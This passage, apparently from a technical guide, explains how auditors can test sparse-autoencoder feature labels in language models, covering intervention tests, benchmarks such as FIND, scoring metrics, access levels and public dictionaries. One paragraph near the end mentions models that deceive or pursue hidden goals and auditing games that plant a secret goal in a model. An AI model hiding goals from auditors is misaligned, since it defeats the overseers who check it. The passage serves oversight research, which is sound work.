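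Output-based labels can describe only what the model's tokens can express, which is a problem for a feature that tracks something like a word's position in the text. The researchers also did not separate the tokens a feature promotes from those it suppresses, so a feature labeled "war" could make the model less likely to mention war.

### Why an association doesn't determine an effect

Many searches for important features start by finding features that are more active when the model gives a certain answer. Researchers then steer or ablate those features. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues analyzed whether the associations between feature activity and answers can predict the effects of these interventions.

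Suppose features A and B always have the same value in ordinary text, and the output depends only on B. A then predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but steering A alone has no effect. More text won't reveal this, because A and B never differ in it, and the same data would fit a model in which the output depends only on A. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the observed text, associations alone determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

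Someone with the model's weights can calculate the missing information. If $F(H)$ is the log-probability of the model's answer given activations $H$, and $\Delta(H)$ is the change made by the intervention, the approximate effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top\, \nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ is the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with each activation. If that rate is 0.2 along a feature's direction and the intervention adds 0.5 times that direction, the predicted change in log-probability is 0.1. The calculation takes one backward pass per prompt.

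Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with ones based on associations, using dictionaries for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For features chosen by a statistical importance test, the calculated effect of steering was typically 3% to 5% of the effect implied by the association. For single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the association.

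The association's figures are below 50% partly because the association used only a feature's activation on the last token of the prompt. If the feature was active only on earlier tokens, the predicted effect was zero, which counted as wrong. Averaging over all the tokens removed most of this problem, but the associations still overstated the effects overall.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first in the importance test barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but it fits the broader finding that sets of features chosen by their calculated effects produced larger changes on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, for every model and task in the comparison.

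An auditor should therefore treat a claim that a feature "drives" some behavior as untested if the only evidence is a correlation, even one that passed a strict false-discovery test. The gradient is also limited, because it estimates an intervention's effect only on an output the auditor has chosen, and a large effect on one answer doesn't confirm a label.

### Objections to intervention tests

Strong steering can put the model into a state that no real text would produce, so the result may be poor evidence of what the feature does in normal use. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount based on a feature's highest observed activation, the calculated effect had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the calculated effect by more than half for most features.

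A researcher can keep the feature's value within the range it reaches in real text and report results at several intervention strengths. Matching the KL divergence, as Paulo and colleagues did, makes comparisons between features fairer, but it limits only how much the output changes, not how unusual the internal state is. Copying a value from another real run, as in the test with years, guarantees that the value itself is normal, but its combination with everything else in the new text may still be unusual.

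Another objection is that several features can have the same effect. If two features both promote "war", ablating one may change little because the other is still active, making a correct label seem wrong. Steering has the opposite weakness, since both features would pass a test for the label "war" even though the label doesn't distinguish them.

Ablating similar features together can reveal backups. If removing either one alone has no effect but removing both does, they probably share the role. To test whether a label is specific, the judge should compare the feature with similar ones. The output test described above used two random features, which a judge can often rule out even with a vague label. Using features with similar directions would make the test much harder and show whether the label "war" is specific enough.

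The outcome also often depends on a language model's judgment. Llama 3.1 8B wrote and scored the labels for intervention scoring, and GPT-4o mini wrote labels and was the judge in the output test. A judge that associates crime with deception might accept the label "deception" for a feature that makes the model write crime stories.

An auditor can measure many effects without a judge, either by listing the expected tokens before the test and measuring how their probabilities change, or by using a task with a single right answer, as in the tests with past tenses and capital cities. These methods are harder to apply to a label such as "sarcasm", which no list of tokens can capture. Here the auditor can compare the real label with shuffled ones and have people read some of the continuations without knowing which feature produced them.

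### Functions with known descriptions

Nobody knows the correct label of a real feature, and even a good intervention test can't reveal it. Researchers can instead measure a method's errors on cases they built themselves. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations to test training methods this way, and other teams have trained whole models with a hidden objective. *FIND*, a benchmark by Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), tests how well a language model can describe a function whose definition is known.

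FIND has more than 2,000 functions. About 1,000 work on numbers and 1,000 on strings of letters, for example by reversing them. Others imitate parts of a language model. A concept function takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely it relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. A relation function might return each country's capital but give "undefined" for countries in South America. The language model Vicuna 13B computes both kinds of function. In a check of the concept functions, words that people had chosen to match the hidden concepts scored 0.85 on average, and words for other concepts scored 0.08.

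GPT-4 tried to describe the functions using inputs it chose itself, a fixed set of ten examples, or those examples followed by its own tests. To grade a description, another language model read it and chose which of three examples came from the function. Random guessing would score 0.33.

| Function type | Own inputs | Examples only | Examples and own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
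| Relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Without examples, GPT-4 did much worse on concepts because it tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a narrow concept such as arachnids. Finding text that activates a rare feature is a similar problem.

Scores depended heavily on the grading method. For functions on strings, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 when the grader had to pick one example out of three, but when GPT-4 had to write code that reproduced the function's outputs exactly, it succeeded only 23% of the time. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best system working from its own inputs failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often described the general behavior correctly but missed exceptions, such as a region where the function behaves differently.

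GPT-4 could also misdescribe a function after collecting the right data. One function fell from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input rose, with nearly all of the drop between 4 and 8. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, so its results included the drop, but it reported that the function fell between −6 and 0. Someone who read only the description would have no reason to doubt it.

These results are from 2023, and current models would probably do better. But FIND is easier than labeling real features in one way, because its designers started from a short, correct description of each function. Many real features may have no such description, as the manual check by Meng and colleagues suggested. A method that fails on FIND is unlikely to be reliable on real features, but one that succeeds could still produce confident labels for features that have no simple description.

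### A dictionary built from labeled concepts

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small to get a known answer inside a real model. Earlier research had identified three facts that the model uses to complete the sentence: the name that should come next (Mary), the name that occurs twice (John), and which of the two comes first.

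For each value of each fact, they computed a direction by averaging. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{the answer is Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,a\,]$$

where $a$ stands for the activations at one place in the model. The overall average plus one direction for each of the three facts should then approximately rebuild the activations for any sentence of this type. To change the answer from Mary to Alex inside the model, a researcher subtracts the Mary direction and adds the Alex one.

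This reference dictionary passed three tests that Makelov and colleagues then applied to sparse autoencoders. First, the model could do the task with the rebuilt activations and did worse when they were removed. Second, editing one fact changed the output as expected. Third, the features' labels agreed with their effects. An autoencoder may divide the same information differently, so the tests do not require it to find the same directions. They compare how well each dictionary controls the model, rather than measuring the percentage of planted features recovered.

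Autoencoders did find features with clear meanings for the task. Two newer designs, TopK and Gated, came close to the reference dictionary in separating the three facts and controlling the output. But this result applies to autoencoders trained on sentences from the task itself. Public dictionaries are trained on general text, where such sentences are a tiny fraction of the data. Makelov and colleagues also found that autoencoders tended to split a single concept into too many features.

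The reference dictionary is also less certain to be correct than a FIND function. The three facts come from earlier research on how the model performs the task, and Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of facts matters a great deal. A new task would need its own analysis before anyone could build a reference dictionary for it. An auditor could do this for a few important behaviors, but the results would not show whether labels on unrelated features are right.

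### Testing the scores themselves

Known answers can also show whether a score detects bad labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* starts with a label known to be correct and damages it in two ways. The missing labels test removes half of the inputs that the label covers, which makes it too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases.

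Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million passages. These are the scores for a perfect label and the two damaged ones.

| Score | Correct label | Half missing | Twice as broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes for the broad label because the 1,000 wrong passages are only 0.1% of those where the feature is inactive. The change is even smaller for rarer features. Detection scores use balanced accuracy, so they have the same weakness.

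The researchers ran both tests on 18 scores, using real units from image and language models. They counted a score as detecting the damage if it fell by more than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale. They also tested whether each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using units with known meanings, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, which each stand for one category. In the last column, 1 is perfect and guessing gives a value close to 0.

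| Score | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, the F1 score, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the Jaccard index. The last two rows show the same formula applied to different samples. Correlation did best when the inputs were sampled uniformly, but it failed the extra labels test when half the inputs came from the strongest activations, as in OpenAI's simulation test. This helps explain how explanations with GPT-4 scores above 0.8 could average an F1 score of only 0.56.

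The final neurons of a classifier are unusually easy cases, because training forces each one to match its category. The ranking figures may therefore be too optimistic for sparse-autoencoder features. The weakness of balanced accuracy carries over more reliably, because it follows from the arithmetic of rare activations, not the kind of unit. Adding broader real categories instead of random inputs gave almost the same results. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, and the tests apply only to explanations of which inputs activate a unit.

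Scores based on newly written text, such as SAEExplainer's generative accuracy and the input test for output-based labels, have the opposite bias because they don't measure what a label leaves out. The 2023 test of GPT-4's explanations avoided this bias by measuring recall on existing text that activated the neurons.

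## How outside parties can inspect a dictionary

Most of the tests described so far require something that only the developer might have, such as the model, the dictionary or the record of an earlier test. An outside auditor's conclusions therefore depend on how much access they have and how independent their evidence is of the developer's.

### Three kinds of independence

An auditor is independent of the developer if the developer can't choose the questions, change the results or block publication. Independence also depends on the auditor's funding and ties to companies whose tools the auditor uses. Chen, for example, declares no affiliation with or funding from the company that makes Jev, the main scorer in the study of structural shortcuts.

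The auditor should also choose text and features independently of the developer. Neuronpedia takes its examples for one Gemma 3 27B dictionary from two public collections of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from the same two collections when they adapted their dictionaries to chat models. An auditor outside Google who read only those examples would still rely on Google's choice of text, and could miss a label that fails on legal documents. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues tested four features they had picked for their straightforward meanings, and a second team that tested the same four would learn little about the other features.

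Finally, the check should be independent of the models that wrote the labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the label "levels of impact, difficulty, value" for a feature in that Gemma 3 dictionary. Another Gemini model grading this label might miss the same errors, so people or a model from a different developer would be a stronger check.

An audit can be independent in one way but not in others. If a university team had GPT-4o mini grade labels that the same model had written, using the developer's examples, the audit would be independent only of the developer. Meng and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen features by hand, so their audit did not depend on the labeling model or on any selection of features by the developer, but they judged the labels from the strongest activating examples.

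### Five levels of access

The table lists five levels of access. Each level includes the ones above it.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Repeated and vague labels | Whether any label is true |
| Labels with examples chosen by someone else | Whether a label fits those examples | How the label does on other text |
| Activations on the auditor's own text | Precision, recall, near misses and shuffled labels | Effects on the output, unless the service also offers steering |
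| Dictionary and model weights | Effects of removing or adding a feature, silent features and reconstruction error | Whether another training run would produce the same features |
| The means to train a second dictionary | Recurrence under other seeds, frozen controls and some missing concepts | Concepts that both dictionaries lack |

Even the lower levels can reveal serious problems. McCann counted collisions using only a list of labels and the features they belonged to. Meng and colleagues found many inaccurate labels just by comparing them with activating examples. But neither check can confirm that a label is accurate, because the auditor can't look for text on which the label fails.

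To inspect a dictionary, an outside auditor needs to get feature activations for their own text, but they may not need to run the model themselves. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes a public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Neuronpedia runs this model as a service, so a user can send a passage and get back either one feature's activations or a list of the most active features.

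An auditor who uses a hosted service has to trust the operator to run the right model and dictionary and return the real values. The operator can also see the auditor's text. Neuronpedia saves the results of searches and steering experiments but not one-time activation tests. Other users can't browse the saved results unless someone shares the link. An auditor testing a secret trigger phrase or a client's chat logs should use their own copy of the model.

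Having the weights solves both problems, but repeating the training also requires the training settings, enough computing power, and the original text or something close to it. Without similar text, a second dictionary may differ from the first because of the text rather than the random seed.

### What Neuronpedia stores

Neuronpedia is the main public source of labels and examples. In March 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and more than four terabytes of data, covering 11 models, over 60 million features, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. Anyone can run a private copy of the site and load their own model and dictionary into it.

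These totals average only about 50 stored activations per feature. At least ten million or so features probably had no explanation, since some features have several. In 2025, for example, the page for another feature in the same Gemma 3 dictionary listed none. An auditor who samples from the list of labels would miss such features and overstate how much of the dictionary is labeled.

According to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, all the site's data is publicly available through an API, which other programs can query. Complete downloads exist for only some dictionaries, but Neuronpedia says it can usually prepare others within 48 hours of a request. An auditor should get the complete list of features before drawing a random sample, because searching by topic or label will not produce a random sample.

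Many labels have never been tested, and the page for "levels of impact, difficulty, value", for example, has no scores. Neuronpedia generated many older labels by giving the strongest activations to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, and it used the same two models for the labels it scored. Users can add their own explanations and vote on existing ones. Votes show which labels people like, but a voter may have read only the strongest examples.

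Outsiders can also write good labels. An early version of the site was a game in which players explained neurons. Lin reports that it collected more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Because players chose what to submit, this result is consistent with Bills and colleagues' finding that year that human explanations beat GPT-4's on average, and it doesn't show that a typical player would do as well on a random neuron.

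The amount of text used to label features varies widely. For one feature of a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, labeled "references to datasets and their usability", Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature was active on 0.004% of those tokens, or about 126, fewer than the 140 separate passages that Paulo and colleagues used to write and score a label. For the Gemma 3 dictionary, Neuronpedia used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 10 million would be active about 12 times in that sample but would probably not be active at all in the smaller one.

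Some feature pages show labels from two models. For one Gemma 2 9B feature, GPT-4o mini wrote "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "dashboard".

Neuronpedia displays both labels, and they lead to different predictions for a passage about a car's dashboard. An auditor can test such a passage to see which label is better.

### Records of earlier scores

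A stored scoring run should let an outsider recompute the score, but Neuronpedia's runs are incomplete. Chen found that they contain each passage's text, its activations and the scorer's verdict, but not which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks.

Even the score computed from the stored verdicts differed from the score on the website in 112 of 1,001 runs, although the averages were close.

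Chen found only one dictionary with many stored runs, the one for GPT-2 small. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, only 12 of the first 1,200 features had any. An auditor of a newer dictionary will usually have to do the scoring from scratch.

EleutherAI made its scoring pipeline public in July 2024 and said it planned to put its GPT-2 explanations on Neuronpedia so that others could look for cases where they fail. In the current version of the pipeline, called delphi, a code change reversed the effect of the "center_examples" setting. Chen found that switching it on now leaves the passages uncentered. An auditor who repeated an older test with the same setting could get different passages without noticing, so a report should identify the exact version of the code as well as the settings.

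### Public dictionaries

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, with hundreds of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3. The license lets anyone reuse the weights if they give credit.

Gemma Scope 2 also lets an auditor check some features against other training runs without training a new dictionary. At four layers of each model, McDougall and colleagues provide dictionaries trained with extra random seeds, for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. The check is less direct for features in dictionaries of other sizes, because a feature can split or merge when the size changes.

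Outsiders cannot retrain one of these dictionaries exactly, because McDougall and colleagues trained them on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training data, which Google has not published. An auditor can come closer with the chat versions, because the user prompts are public and the Gemma models wrote the replies.

McDougall and colleagues used a detection test to evaluate labels and report that features that activate less often tend to be slightly easier to interpret. Their graph covers four layers of the one-billion-parameter model, so an auditor could use the public weights to check whether the pattern holds for the 27-billion-parameter model. They also state that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of dictionary quality.

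The Google DeepMind team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still hopes the tools will be useful to others. Outsiders may have to do most of the work of finding and correcting bad labels.

*Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, covering several places within every layer. Each dictionary has about 32,000 or 128,000 features, which makes about 21 million if half are of each size. The researchers also tested whether the dictionaries still work on longer passages and on fine-tuned versions of the model. An auditor should repeat the fine-tuning test when a company applies a public dictionary to its own fine-tuned model, because labels that were accurate for the original model may not be for the new one.

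*Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's 2026 release, reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its dictionaries, which were trained on in-house text. Outsiders can count the features that never activate on their own text, but a higher count would not refute the claim, since the number depends on the text. The developers also excluded activations of extreme size from training. In two of the models, these occurred mostly on the first token of a passage. An auditor should report results for first tokens separately, because the dictionaries were not trained on those extremes.

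An auditor's level of access depends partly on their resources. In June 2026, Neuronpedia's page for *Qwen-Scope* did not let users run their own text, so auditors who relied on the website could only compare labels with stored examples. Those with the hardware could download the weights and run any test that needs them.

A separate release, *REINS-SAE*, has dictionaries for two Qwen3.5 models, including the two-billion-parameter base model that *Qwen-Scope* also covers. An auditor can check whether a feature appears in both releases. If it does, it doesn't depend on one team's training choices. Otherwise, the difference could come from the training text, the dictionary's size or design, or the random seed. *REINS-SAE* doesn't include the training text or the passages that activate each feature, so the auditor would have to collect examples first.

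### Closed models

With a closed model, an outsider usually has only the labels and examples that the developer decides to publish. In 2025, Anthropic released code for tracing how a model's features contribute to a particular answer (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). The code works on popular models with public weights, so outsiders can test the method on those models, but a good result for Llama does not show whether a particular label for Claude is right.

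Permission to evaluate a model doesn't necessarily include access to its features. An evaluator who can send prompts and read answers can learn a lot about the model's behavior, but can't check the dictionary's feature labels. Access to the model's written reasoning doesn't help either, because that text doesn't contain the activations. The audits described here are possible only if the access agreement explicitly includes the dictionary and its activations.

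A developer could allow a useful audit without sharing the weights. It could first publish a cryptographic hash of the dictionary file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The auditor would then pick features at random and send passages of text, and the developer would return those features' activations on them. If the auditor could later confirm that the file matched the hash, the developer could not replace a bad feature without being detected after learning which ones the auditor had picked.

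This arrangement still depends on the developer reporting the activations honestly. Sending some passages twice would catch careless errors, but a dishonest developer could return the same false value both times. To rule that out, the auditor would have to run the model on the developer's own computers, or watch someone else do it. On-site access would also allow interventions, which exchanging passages does not.

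Even full access may not reveal whether the model is hiding something, which is the question that matters most to the public. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether sparse autoencoders can verify that a model is reasoning faithfully, planning to deceive or pursuing hidden goals. They suggest auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret goal and another team tries to find it. A success would show that the tools can help in a case with a known answer. To show that the dictionary made the difference, the game would need a comparison team with the same time and model but no dictionary, because the goal might be easy to find from the model's answers or training data.

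### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer publishes a labeled dictionary of a million features for an open model, and a company plans to use three of the features as alarms. The company hires an auditor to find out how many labels are wrong and whether the three alarms work.

Before reading any labels, the auditor writes down what counts as a wrong label, which text and scorers to use, and when to stop. They draw 400 features at random from the full million, including silent and unlabeled ones, and publish the plan with a date.

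Chen tested 40 neurons in a trial run, then fixed the main test and the wording of each possible conclusion before running the test on all 400. Jev scored higher than GPT-4's published simulations on 256 of the 400, and on 232 of the 360 outside the trial. Reporting both figures lets readers see that the trial neurons did not produce the result.

**2. Rebuilding the activations.** The auditor runs the model and dictionary on passages with published activations and checks that the values match. This should happen before any scoring, because a small processing error can invalidate the scores. When Chen left out the beginning-of-text marker, for example, the first real token typically received 84% of the dictionary's total activation. Once the values match, the auditor collects new passages from several sources, including the company's own logs.

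**3. Running the controls.** The auditor scores the 400 labels with a model that did not write them, then repeats the test with shuffled labels, with rules that ignore the labels, and with a new sample of passages. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, one detection run with 200 passages per feature would cost about five dollars. Frozen controls and extra seeds cost far more because they require training, so the auditor may have to limit them to one layer or use seeds the developer has released.

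**4. Search by risk.** The auditor then tests the three alarm features, and any others that might matter to the company, on near misses and on cases where the alarm should go off. If the company believes a feature controls the model's behavior, the auditor also uses interventions to test it. The auditor keeps these results separate from those of the random sample.

**5. Review by people.** Two people judge the labels in the random sample, with false labels mixed in, without seeing who wrote them or how they scored. If each reviewer spends five minutes per label, 400 labels would take about 67 hours in total, excluding the false ones. Staff time therefore costs much more than the scoring model.

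**6. The auditor publishes the items and the failures.** The report includes every test passage, mark, prompt and verdict, the versions of the code and models, and a hash of each file. It also lists tests that broke and features that the auditor could not test. Chen reported discarding one set of passages before scoring because its peaks clustered in the wrong places. Chen also dropped 88 of 11,590 passages for which the open simulator produced no usable result, and reported the number instead of counting them as zeros.

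Publishing everything can conflict with copyright or privacy. Neuronpedia doesn't state a license for its text, so Chen plans to release hashes of the passages, and readers can download the passages themselves from the site. Readers can't download a company's private logs, so an auditor who uses them may have to let a second auditor inspect them in confidence. Published passages can also end up in the training data of future scorers, so the next audit should use new passages.

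The developer will probably correct the labels that failed. If 40 of the 400 were wrong, fixing those 40 would make the sample perfect but leave nearly all of the estimated 100,000 wrong labels in the dictionary. Checking whether the dictionary has improved would require a new random sample.
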